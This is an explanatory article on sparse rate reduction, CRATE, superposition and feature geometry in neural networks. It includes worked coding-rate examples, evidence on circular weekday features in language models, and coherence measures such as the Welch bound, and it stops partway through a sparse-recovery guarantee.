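# Sparse, axis-aligned and incoherent features as a goal of representation learning, and the superposition problem

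## The goal, its origin and the ideas it rests on

Representation learning is the part of machine learning concerned with turning raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into lists of numbers that a computer can use more easily. In a neural network, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the new list is that layer's representation of the input. The people who build a network choose how it is trained, but not what the numbers end up standing for.

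So what makes one representation better than another? For a long time the usual answer referred to a task. If the job is to tell cats from dogs, a good representation keeps whatever separates cats from dogs and drops the rest. Tishby and Zaslavsky applied a mathematical form of this idea, the "information bottleneck", to deep networks in 2015. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, argue that this no longer fits practice. Developers now train one large network with no particular task in view and adapt it to many tasks afterwards, so the representation has to keep nearly everything essential about the data. Their own answer is a list of four properties:

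1. A good representation is compressed: its vectors stay close to simple shapes with no more dimensions than the data really have, so that a short code can store them.
2. It is linearised: those shapes are flat, like lines and planes, and not curved.
3. It is sparse: the shapes for different parts of the data overlap as little as possible, and they line up with the network's individual neurons.
4. It is consistent: a decoder can turn the representation back into the input, or at least into data distributed like the inputs.

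"Sparse" covers two demands here, that features overlap little (incoherence) and that they align with the neurons. The two are easy to confuse, but a representation can meet one without the other.

### A layer with three neurons

A layer with only three neurons produces three numbers for each input, say $(2, 0, 0)$, which form its activation vector. We can picture this vector as an arrow in ordinary space, with one axis for each neuron. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, too many to picture this way, but the arithmetic is the same.

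A vector has a length and a direction. For example, $(2,0,0)$ has length 2 and points along the first neuron axis. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, usually model a feature (a property of the input that the network represents, such as "something here is red") as a direction. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Yu and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean the whole activation vector.

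The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how far their directions agree. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For $(2,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ this gives $2/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees. For $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ it gives 0, so the two are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. If two directions are orthogonal, an arrow can grow along one without changing its extent along the other.

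An orthonormal basis is a set of arrows of length 1, all orthogonal to one another, from which one can build every vector in the space by scaling and adding. The neuron axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are one such basis. There are infinitely many others, for example

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1,0), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,-1,0), \qquad u_3 = (0,0,1).$$

Every basis of three-dimensional space has exactly three vectors. A subspace is a flat set of vectors through the origin, and its dimension is the number of vectors in any basis for it. For example, all multiples of $(1,1,0)$ form a line, which has dimension 1, and all vectors of the form $(a,b,0)$ form a plane, which has dimension 2.

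The $\ell^0$ count is the number of nonzero entries in a vector, and the $\ell^1$ norm is the sum of their absolute values. Rotating all the vectors together can change both measures, though it preserves lengths and cosines. For example, rotating $(2,0,0)$ to point along $u_1$ gives roughly $(1.41, 1.41, 0)$, which raises the $\ell^0$ count from 1 to 2 and the $\ell^1$ norm from 2 to about 2.83.

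Suppose that the layer represents three features, along $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. These directions are orthogonal, so they are as incoherent as possible, but two of them are spread across neurons 1 and 2, so they are not axis-aligned. Yu and colleagues' older measure of quality, rate reduction, cannot detect this problem because it has the same value before and after a rotation. They therefore add a penalty on the $\ell^0$ count. In practice they replace the count with the $\ell^1$ norm, which is much easier to optimise. The $\ell^0$ count treats an entry of 0.001 just like an entry of 1,000, so shrinking an entry does not lower the penalty until the entry reaches zero.

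### Neurons that respond to several things

People who want to interpret a neural network would like each neuron to represent one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. For example, a single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The definition in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that intervening on the neuron's activation affects the behaviour associated with each concept.

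The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out this pigeonhole argument.

In the three-neuron example, suppose that red, wheels and fur lie along the three axes, and that a fourth feature, printed text, lies along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. This direction has a cosine of about 0.58 with each axis, so text at strength 1 adds 0.58 to every neuron, and all three neurons become polysemantic. Worse, the activation vector $(1,1,1)$ is now ambiguous. It could mean red, wheels and fur together, each at strength 1, or text alone at strength 1.73. Knowing that features are rare and seldom occur together can resolve the ambiguity, because one active feature is then much more likely than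 three. Rarity is central to Elhage and colleagues' account because rarely active features seldom occur together, so the benefit of representing extra features may outweigh the errors from overlap.

Superposition therefore makes a network hard to interpret. Individual neurons respond to mixtures of features, and the directions that correspond to single features are unlabeled and not known in advance. Even finding these directions may not be enough. In the example, measuring $(1,1,1)$ along each of the four directions gives a positive reading for every feature, though text may be the only one present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly defines superposition in terms of both overlapping feature directions and whether a decoder of a given class can recover them.

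Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Features along $u_1$ and $u_2$ both affect neuron 1, even though that layer had three neurons for three features. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

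### From principal components to CRATE

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces the four properties back to principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson studied in 1901 and Harold Hotelling studied independently in 1933. The method looks for the single flat subspace closest to a set of data points. If the activation vectors of the three-neuron layer all fell near one plane, it would find that plane, and two numbers would then describe each input almost as well as three. The method already involves compression, flatness and decoding in their simplest form.

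Independent component analysis began in the 1980s as a simple mathematical model of memory. It too treats each data point as a weighted sum of fixed directions, but it requires the weights to vary independently of one another and not follow a bell curve. The directions no longer have to be orthogonal. One popular version assumes that each weight is usually zero, which is close to sparse coding, where every data point is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of directions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images and found components that resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Finding the right few entries is intractable in general, but in the early 2000s David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao worked out when minimising the $\ell^1$ norm recovers them.

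Sparse coding commonly used dictionaries with more directions than the space has dimensions decades before anyone spoke of superposition in language models. The sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers now use to extract features from trained networks descend directly from this work, as do the networks developed by Yi Ma, of the University of Hong Kong and Berkeley, and his collaborators.

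Ma's group introduced rate reduction in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020). Rate reduction is the difference between the number of bits needed to encode all the vectors together and the number needed when each class of data has its own code. Training makes this difference as large as possible. At the optimum, the subspaces for different classes are orthogonal. The proof requires the dimensions of the classes to add up to no more than the dimension of the whole space, so that there is room for these subspaces.

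The next idea was to derive the network itself. A standard way to increase a quantity is to take many small steps uphill, and each layer of a network can be read as one such step. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) derived a network this way, layer by layer from the input forwards, without the backpropagation that normally sets a network's parameters. Chan, Yu and You developed the construction at length in *ReduNet* (2021; later papers cite the 2022 version). They call the result a "white-box" network because every operation in it has a stated mathematical purpose. Yu and colleagues concede that direct implementations of ReduNet did not compete with ordinary networks on real data at scale.

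Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022) then set out the philosophy in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*. Tsao is a neuroscientist, and the paper is meant to apply to brains too. The first principle, parsimony, means finding the low-dimensional structure in observations and reorganising it compactly. The principle doesn't call for the shortest possible codes, because they are intractable to compute and have no usable structure left. The second principle, self-consistency, requires that a system can regenerate what it observed from its own representation. Each principle rules out a trivial way of satisfying the other. A classifier that maps every picture of an apple to the same code is parsimonious, but it fails self-consistency because it can't regenerate the particular apple in the picture. Parsimony excludes systems that are consistent only because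 they memorise everything, without finding any structure.

The 2022 paper already lists compression, linearisation and "sparsification", but it defines the last only as giving different classes independent or maximally incoherent subspaces, without requiring alignment with the neuron axes. Yu and colleagues added axis alignment in 2023 with CRATE, their "coding-rate transformer", and the new penalty on nonzero entries. CRATE resembles the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its layers alternate between a step that compresses the representation and one that makes it sparse. Yu and colleagues report performance close to that of ordinary transformers on a range of image and text tasks, but say that they did not aim for records and could not test at industrial scale. The 2026 textbook covers this whole line of work, from principal components to a version of CRATE for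 text, and bases it on the single assumption that high-dimensional data from a predictable world have low-dimensional structure.

### A question about room

CRATE also drew attention outside its own field. Soon after the paper came out, an enthusiastic post titled *Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety and other topics. The post argued that if the features inside such a network really were sparse, orthogonal and axis-aligned, they should be easy to interpret, and people might one day reason mathematically about what the network does.

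But a footnote on the word "axis-aligned" points out a difficulty: interpretability researchers think that language models have many more features than dimensions, in which case the features can't all be orthogonal and lie along the neuron axes. Three neurons, for example, give only three axes, and no fourth direction is orthogonal to all of them. The author wrote that how to resolve this was "not fully clear to me" and guessed that much would depend on the word "approximately". Perhaps the most common features get the cleanest directions, and rarer ones take whichever directions overlap least with the rest.

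The post's author ended up asking for a second opinion, but the replies did not give one. One commenter, who had skimmed the paper, found few concrete measurements of interpretability beyond some attention maps. The author replied that there were more, including a neuron that responded to animals' heads and another that responded to legs. Those examples came from image networks, however, and the largest language models in the paper were only about the size of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019).

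## Compressed and linear representations

The entries of an activation vector are real numbers, so storing the vector exactly could take infinitely many bits. To measure how compressed a representation is, we therefore have to allow a stored vector to differ from the original by a distance of about $\epsilon$. The coding rate estimates how many bits per vector are enough to store the representation with this error.

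### Counting balls

Buchanan and colleagues derive the formula geometrically. They treat a layer's activation vectors as a cloud of points, cover the cloud with balls of radius $\epsilon$, and number the balls. They store each vector as the number of the ball it falls into, and decode it as the centre of that ball. With $M$ balls, each number takes $\log_2 M$ bits.

To estimate $M$, divide the volume of the cloud by the volume of one ball. Let $d$ be the number of neurons and $n$ the number of vectors, and write the vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$. If the vectors average to zero, the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top/n$ measure how widely they spread along $d$ orthogonal directions. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of an ellipsoid that fits the cloud. Now blur every vector with random noise of typical length $\epsilon$. The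 noise alone has the matrix $(\epsilon^2/d)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and it fills roughly one ball. Dividing the volume of the blurred cloud by the volume of the noise gives

$$M \approx \frac{\sqrt{\det\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{d}I + \frac{1}{n}ZZ^\top\right)}}{\sqrt{\det\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{d}I\right)}} = \sqrt{\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right)},$$

and the coding rate is the logarithm of this number:

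$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right).$$

Logarithms to base 2 give bits. Natural logarithms give nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

The formula splits into one term for each direction. If $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the vectors' squared extents along direction $i$, then

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1 + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\lambda_i\right).$$

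A direction along which the vectors do not extend contributes $\log 1 = 0$. Vectors in a plane therefore need bits for only two directions, however many neurons the layer has. Once the vectors extend far along some direction, doubling their extent there adds only one more bit.

The ball count is an approximation that works well only if the cloud is much larger than a ball. One can also derive the same formula by starting with data in a linear subspace and rounding off their coordinates.

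### Rate reduction, with an example

A low coding rate is not a sensible goal on its own, because a layer that outputs zero for every input has a coding rate of zero. Rate reduction avoids this by comparing two ways of coding the same vectors. Suppose that labels sort the $n$ vectors into $K$ groups, and that group $k$ has $n_k$ vectors, the columns of $Z_k$. If each group has its own code, the average cost per vector is

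$$R^c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n_k\epsilon^2}Z_kZ_k^\top\right),$$

and the rate reduction is $\Delta R = R(Z) - R^c(Z)$. The formula leaves out the bits needed to record which group each vector belongs to. Longer vectors increase $\Delta R$, so a fair comparison also has to fix their size, for example by giving every vector length 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so $d = 2$, and four vectors of length 1, two on each of two lines through the origin. With $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, the factor in front of $ZZ^\top$ is $2/(4 \times 0.5) = 1$, and the factor for each group of two vectors is $2/(2 \times 0.5) = 2$.

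Each group consists of two unit vectors on one line, so its total squared extent is 2 along the line and 0 perpendicular to it. The determinant for the group is $(1 + 2\times 2)(1 + 0) = 5$. Each group holds half of the vectors and contributes $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\ln 5$, so $R^c = \tfrac12\ln 5 \approx 0.805$ nats, whatever the angle between the lines.

For all four vectors together the angle $\theta$ does matter. The eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ are $2 + 2\cos\theta$ and $2 - 2\cos\theta$, which gives

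$$\det(I + ZZ^\top) = (3 + 2\cos\theta)(3 - 2\cos\theta) = 9 - 4\cos^2\theta.$$

| Angle between the lines | Determinant | $R(Z)$ in nats | $R^c(Z)$ in nats | $\Delta R$ in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |
| 45° | 7 | 0.973 | 0.805 | 0.168 |
| 90° | 9 | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 |

Separate codes save nothing when the lines coincide and save the most when the lines are at 90 degrees. But going from 80 to 90 degrees adds only about 0.007 nats to the saving, so nearly orthogonal lines do almost as well as exactly orthogonal ones.

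Yu and colleagues omit the weights $n_k/n$ when they print the formula for known groups. Without these weights, all three differences in this example would be negative (about −0.80, −0.64 and −0.51), but their order would stay the same.

### What the best arrangement looks like

Right angles are best in general, given enough room. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* proves this for vectors whose total squared length in each group equals the number of vectors in it. Suppose that group $k$ may occupy at most $d_k$ dimensions. If

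$$d \geq d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K,$$

then at every global maximum of $\Delta R$ the subspaces of different groups are mutually orthogonal. If $\epsilon$ is also small enough (specifically, $\epsilon^4 < \min_k \frac{n_k}{n}\frac{d^2}{d_k^2}$), each group uses all $d_k$ of its dimensions and spreads equally along all of them, except possibly one.

Two lines in a plane only just satisfy the condition $d \geq \sum_k d_k$, since $1 + 1 = 2$, and a third line would violate it. The original experiments also satisfied it. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network whose last layer had 128 dimensions. Each class came to occupy about 10 to 12 dimensions, so the ten classes needed at most about 120. If every feature in a large language model counts as a group, and there are more features than dimensions, the condition fails even when each feature needs only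 one dimension.

The theorem describes the global maxima, but training might get stuck at a worse point. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the objective that replaces the fixed lengths with a small penalty on the vectors' total squared length. It proves that the groups also lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces at every local maximum. Every other point where the slope is zero is a strict saddle, meaning the function still curves upward in some direction. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely escapes such points.

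Their theorem holds whether or not the groups fit. At a local maximum, the groups' dimensions always add up to $d$ or less, because groups can lose some or all of their dimensions. When groups differ in size, the smallest get as many dimensions as they can use at the global maximum, and the largest may get none, so that all their vectors are zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some local maxima would be better representations than the global one. In their test with four groups of 30, 70, 40 and 60 vectors in 100 dimensions, gradient ascent found such a solution, giving the groups 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions respectively.

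This analysis assumes the vectors can move anywhere, but a real network has to produce them from its inputs. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on equal-sized classes of handwritten digits. The objective matched its theoretical maximum to two decimal places, and the largest cosine between any two class subspaces was 0.011.

### Classes that shrink to a point

Ordinary training for classification leads to a different geometry. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described what happens when this training continues long enough, which they called neural collapse. The vectors of each class converge to their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, move as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. The final classifier comes to choose the class with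 the nearest mean.

Neural collapse is a more extreme form of compression, but it fails self-consistency because the vector records only the class. Yu and colleagues say their approach, which spreads each class out within its subspace, is at odds with neural collapse.

Rate reduction is higher for spread-out classes, as a small example shows. Consider a layer with four dimensions, two classes of four unit vectors each, and $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$ as before. If each class has collapsed to a single vector and the two vectors are orthogonal, the rate of the common code is $R = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ and the rate of the separate codes is $R^c = \tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.10$, so $\Delta R \approx 0.51$ nats. If each class instead fills a plane of its own, with two vectors along each of two axes, $R^c$ rises to 1.61, but $R$ rises more, to 2.20, so $\Delta R$ grows to about 0.59 nats.

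Full neural collapse does even worse by this measure when there are only two classes. Measured from the overall mean, the two class means are then negatives of each other. The coding rate is the same for a vector and its negative, so $\Delta R$ is zero for these centered vectors, even though a classifier could separate the classes perfectly.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. Buchanan and colleagues report that a network trained with rate reduction classified 94.0% of test images correctly, against 93.9% for the same network trained with cross-entropy. With rate reduction, however, the features of each class spanned many more dimensions, and images whose features lay along the same direction within a class looked alike. When half of the training labels were random, rate reduction reached 84.3% accuracy, against 60.3% for cross-entropy. The extra dimensions therefore barely improved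 accuracy on clean labels, and the reasons to want them are robustness to wrong labels and other possible uses of the representation, such as generating new images.

### When nobody supplies the groups

So far, someone has had to specify which vectors belong together. This is a serious limitation because most data have no labels, and the words in a text do not come sorted into classes. Ma's group has tried several ways to remove this requirement.

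One approach is to search for the groups. Buchanan and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the pair of groups whose merger saves the most bits. They demonstrate it on 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane. With a very small $\epsilon$, every point stays in its own group, and with a very large one, all points end up together. With $\epsilon$ close to the actual noise level, the algorithm finds the three groups. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best grouping, and it assumes that the data are already flat, which raw images and text are not.

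Another way is to make the groups artificially. If we crop, shift or rotate a picture in 50 ways, we know the 50 copies belong together. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* tried this on CIFAR-10, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the resulting vectors into classes. The clustering was 57.0% accurate, or 68.4% after a change to the objective that made the vectors contract first and expand later. With true labels, accuracy on the training data was over 99%. The paper calls the representations learned without labels "far from being optimal".

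A later simplification, SimDINO, works much better. It keeps $R(Z)$ but replaces the coding rate of each group with the cosine similarity between copies of the same picture. On ImageNet, a linear classifier using SimDINO's features reached 77.3% accuracy, against 76.3% for DINO, the more complicated method it simplifies. But the similarity term is highest when all copies of a picture have the same vector, so SimDINO's success is good evidence for expanding the whole representation but weaker evidence for giving each group a subspace to fill.

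CRATE replaces labels with subspaces that the network learns. Its input is a set of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Yu and colleagues model the vector of token $i$ as

$$z_i = U_{s_i}\alpha_i + \sigma w_i.$$

Here $U_1, \dots, U_K$ are orthonormal bases of $K$ subspaces with $p$ dimensions each, and $s_i$ is the index of the subspace the token lies on. The vector $\alpha_i$ holds the token's $p$ coordinates in that subspace, which are Gaussian with mean zero, and $\sigma w_i$ is optional noise. The model describes tokens one at a time and does not specify how the tokens of a sentence or image depend on each other.

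To compute the second half of the rate reduction, one projects all tokens onto each subspace in turn and adds up the coding rates:

$$R^c(Z \mid U_{[K]}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\left(I + \frac{p}{n\epsilon^2}(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right).$$

This version doesn't require knowing which token belongs to which subspace. For the four vectors in the plane, it gives about −0.29 nats when the lines coincide, 0.06 at 45 degrees and 0.41 at 90 degrees. The order is the same as before, but overlap is penalized more because each token now adds to the coding rate of every subspace it is not orthogonal to.

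This answers the objection about labels, but it relies on the strong assumption that each token lies on one subspace. Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is instead the sum of many features that are active at once. For example, the activation for "Tuesday" in a French railway timetable might combine features for a weekday, a language and a subject. Reconciling the two descriptions by giving every combination of features its own subspace would require many subspaces, and they couldn't all be orthogonal. Just 20 features form 1,140 combinations of three, and two combinations that share a feature also share a direction.

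### Why flat?

Compression by itself would allow curved shapes. Yu and colleagues want flat ones because they help with interpolation and extrapolation. Two more common arguments for flat shapes are that later layers can easily read information from them and that features can combine by simple addition. The days of the week are a useful test of these arguments because their vectors lie roughly on a circle in some language models. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart.

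Interpolation means taking a point between two representations and expecting it to stand for something in between. The midpoint of two vectors in a flat set is always in the set, but the midpoint of two different points on a circle lies inside the circle, not on it. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, and the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from it. Interpolation also requires the points in between to represent something in the network, which flatness can't guarantee.

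A layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it reads the input through weighted sums. No weighted sum gives the angle of a point on a circle, but two weighted sums give the point's coordinates in the plane of the circle, which are often enough. For example, if we project the vectors for the seven days onto the direction of Tuesday, Tuesday gives 1, its neighbours give 0.62 and the other days give less, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Tuesday.

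Addition works well for features in orthogonal subspaces, but it is less useful within the circle, where the sum of the vectors for Monday and Tuesday doesn't represent a day. Moving two days ahead is a rotation, which one fixed matrix can perform for every starting day. If both the starting day and the number of days vary, the answer depends on products such as those in $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, which a purely linear step can't compute.

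So the arguments mostly support flat subspaces, and they say little about whether the features inside must be straight lines.

### Circles in language models

This distinction is central to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked when a feature needs several dimensions rather than a single direction. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with dog breeds. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

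They looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the results. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. Changing the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, which is evidence that the models use the circles.

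Engels and colleagues still regard these features as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They propose a version of superposition in which an activation is a sum of vectors from many small, nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of single directions. This is closer to Ma's picture than the usual version is, but it still allows several features per token and far more features than dimensions.

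Buchanan and colleagues would ideally give each subspace the same dimension as the curved structure it replaces, but this is impossible for a circle. A circle has dimension 1, but any continuous map from it to a line sends some different points to the same place, so it needs a plane. Features that wrap around therefore need more dimensions than their own, and every extra dimension counts towards the sum in the condition $d \geq \sum_k d_k$.

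*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) describes what was by then a sizeable literature on such "feature manifolds". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers along a helix, and Modell and colleagues (2025) worked out how shapes in activation space could mirror the structure of a concept. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour smoothly by moving activations along a curve fitted through the seven days of the week. However, Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that regularities in the training data can produce similar shapes, and Feucht and colleagues found that a model may represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

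Gupta and colleagues tested whether points between the weekdays in activation space are meaningful. They fitted a closed curve through the average vectors of the seven days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and moved the activation along it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they intervened close to the output, the change was smoother, which fits the earlier results of Wurgaft and colleagues, who had intervened there.

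The evidence that the space between Monday and Tuesday represents late Monday evening seems weak. Engels and colleagues found that later times shift the representation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant words such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

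When Gupta and colleagues excluded weekday words from the model's output, the effect became weaker but the sevenfold pattern remained, so the seven separate words for the days probably don't fully explain it. For weekdays, then, the interpolation argument fails even along the curve. The evidence covers only one concept in three fairly small models, and time or colour may well behave differently.

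### Is a Gaussian good enough?

The weekdays also show a flaw in the Gaussian model behind the coding rate. The formula depends on the vectors only through $ZZ^\top$, so seven points on a circle, the whole circle and a round Gaussian blob all have the same coding rate when their $ZZ^\top/n$ is the same. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, however, the circle is irreducible, while the blob is reducible because rotating the axes can always split a Gaussian into independent parts.

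Buchanan and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption in three ways. First, the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance, so the formula gives a worst case. Second, mixtures of Gaussians can closely approximate most distributions. Third, the raw data need not be Gaussian, since the network is meant to transform them until they are.

The worst-case bit count can be much higher than the number of bits needed. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits, but numbering the points from one to seven takes only $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. The defence based on mixtures holds if the Gaussians can be centred anywhere. In the token model, however, every Gaussian is centred at zero, so the mixture always gives a vector and its negative the same probability.

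Making Gaussians the target of the transformation avoids both problems, but it can remove useful structure. If each day of the week is its own group and the space has enough dimensions, rate reduction is highest when the seven days lie on seven orthogonal lines, which leaves Monday no closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

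## Incoherence and how it is measured

Yu and colleagues want the parts of a representation to be "statistically incoherent or geometrically orthogonal". This phrase combines a property of the data with a property of directions, and either can hold without the other.

### Directions and strengths

Orthogonality and incoherence describe the directions of features. Incoherent directions have small cosines, and orthogonal ones are the extreme case.

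Correlation and independence describe how the activation strengths of features relate across many inputs. Two strengths are uncorrelated if the best straight-line prediction of one from the other is flat. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence is the stronger condition, since uncorrelated strengths can still depend on each other.

Here are four pairs of features in a layer with two neurons:

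| Features | Directions | Cosine | Correlation | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and whiskers, always present together and equally strong | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | No |
| The same two features | (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Temperature (−1 cold, 0 mild, 1 hot, equally often) and extreme weather (1 if hot or cold, otherwise 0) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | No |
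| Two separate coin flips | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | Yes |

The first pair is orthogonal but perfectly correlated. The second pair is incoherent but not orthogonal. The weather features are uncorrelated, even though the temperature determines whether the weather is extreme. The coin flips are independent, but their directions overlap heavily. The second coin affects both neurons, so their activations are correlated even though the coins are not. Correlated neurons are therefore poor evidence of correlated features.

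Incoherence is confused with lack of correlation partly because the same formula, the cosine, measures both. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) remarks that the cosine between two directions resembles a correlation coefficient. If we list two features' strengths over a thousand inputs and subtract each list's average from its entries, the cosine between the lists is exactly their correlation coefficient.

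*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations for testing sparse autoencoders. One matrix fixes the feature directions, and a separate one controls which features tend to fire together. The benchmark can also arrange features in a tree, so that "golden retriever" fires only when "dog" does, without changing either feature's direction.

### Measuring the overlap of directions

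Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be feature directions of length 1 in a layer with $d$ neurons, and let $W$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Gram matrix $G = W^\top W$ is the cosine between $w_i$ and $w_j$, so the diagonal entries are 1.

Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i^\top w_j|.$$

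A single close pair is enough to make $\mu$ large, even if every other direction is well separated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore find each direction's closest neighbour and average the results. This gives the mean maximum absolute cosine:

$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j \neq i}|w_i^\top w_j|.$$

In the earlier example, red, wheels and fur lie along the three neuron axes and printed text lies along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, so both measures equal 0.58. If the text direction moves close to red, to about $(0.9, 0.31, 0.31)$, mutual coherence rises to 0.90, while the mean maximum rises only to 0.60.

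The Welch bound limits how small $\mu$ can be when there are more directions than dimensions. To derive it, note that the diagonal entries of $G$ are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, which means that their squares add up to at least $N^2/d$. The same sum of squares equals the sum of all squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal gives

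$$\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i^\top w_j)^2 \geq \frac{N(N-d)}{d}.$$

The largest of these $N(N-1)$ squared cosines can't be smaller than their average, so

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}.$$

For four directions in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 1/3. Arrows from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners reach it, so the layer with red, wheels, fur and text could have much less overlap than 0.58. The bound cannot always be reached. Arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners have the smallest possible total squared overlap for five directions in a plane, 7.5, but their largest absolute cosine is 0.81. No five directions in a plane have a smaller one, although the Welch bound is 0.61.

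Random directions give a second point of comparison. The cosine between two random directions is 0 on average and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest cosine in a big set is several times that, because there are so many pairs. For a layer with 768 neurons, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the approximate values are:

| | 3,072 directions | 16,384 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.031 | 0.035 |
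| Typical size of a random cosine | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Mean maximum absolute cosine, random | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mutual coherence, random | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from random directions, pushed them apart for 100 optimisation steps and measured a mean maximum of about 0.15, which is roughly what random directions give without that step. They estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. So finding that a network's feature directions are "nearly orthogonal", with cosines of a few hundredths, is not by itself evidence that training arranged them.

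### How many features can be active at once

Coherence matters because overlapping directions can make an activation vector ambiguous. The classical guarantee against this comes from David Donoho and Michael Elad. Suppose that an activation is a combination of $k$ atoms, which are the directions in a dictionary. No other combination of $k$ or fewer atoms gives the same vector if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

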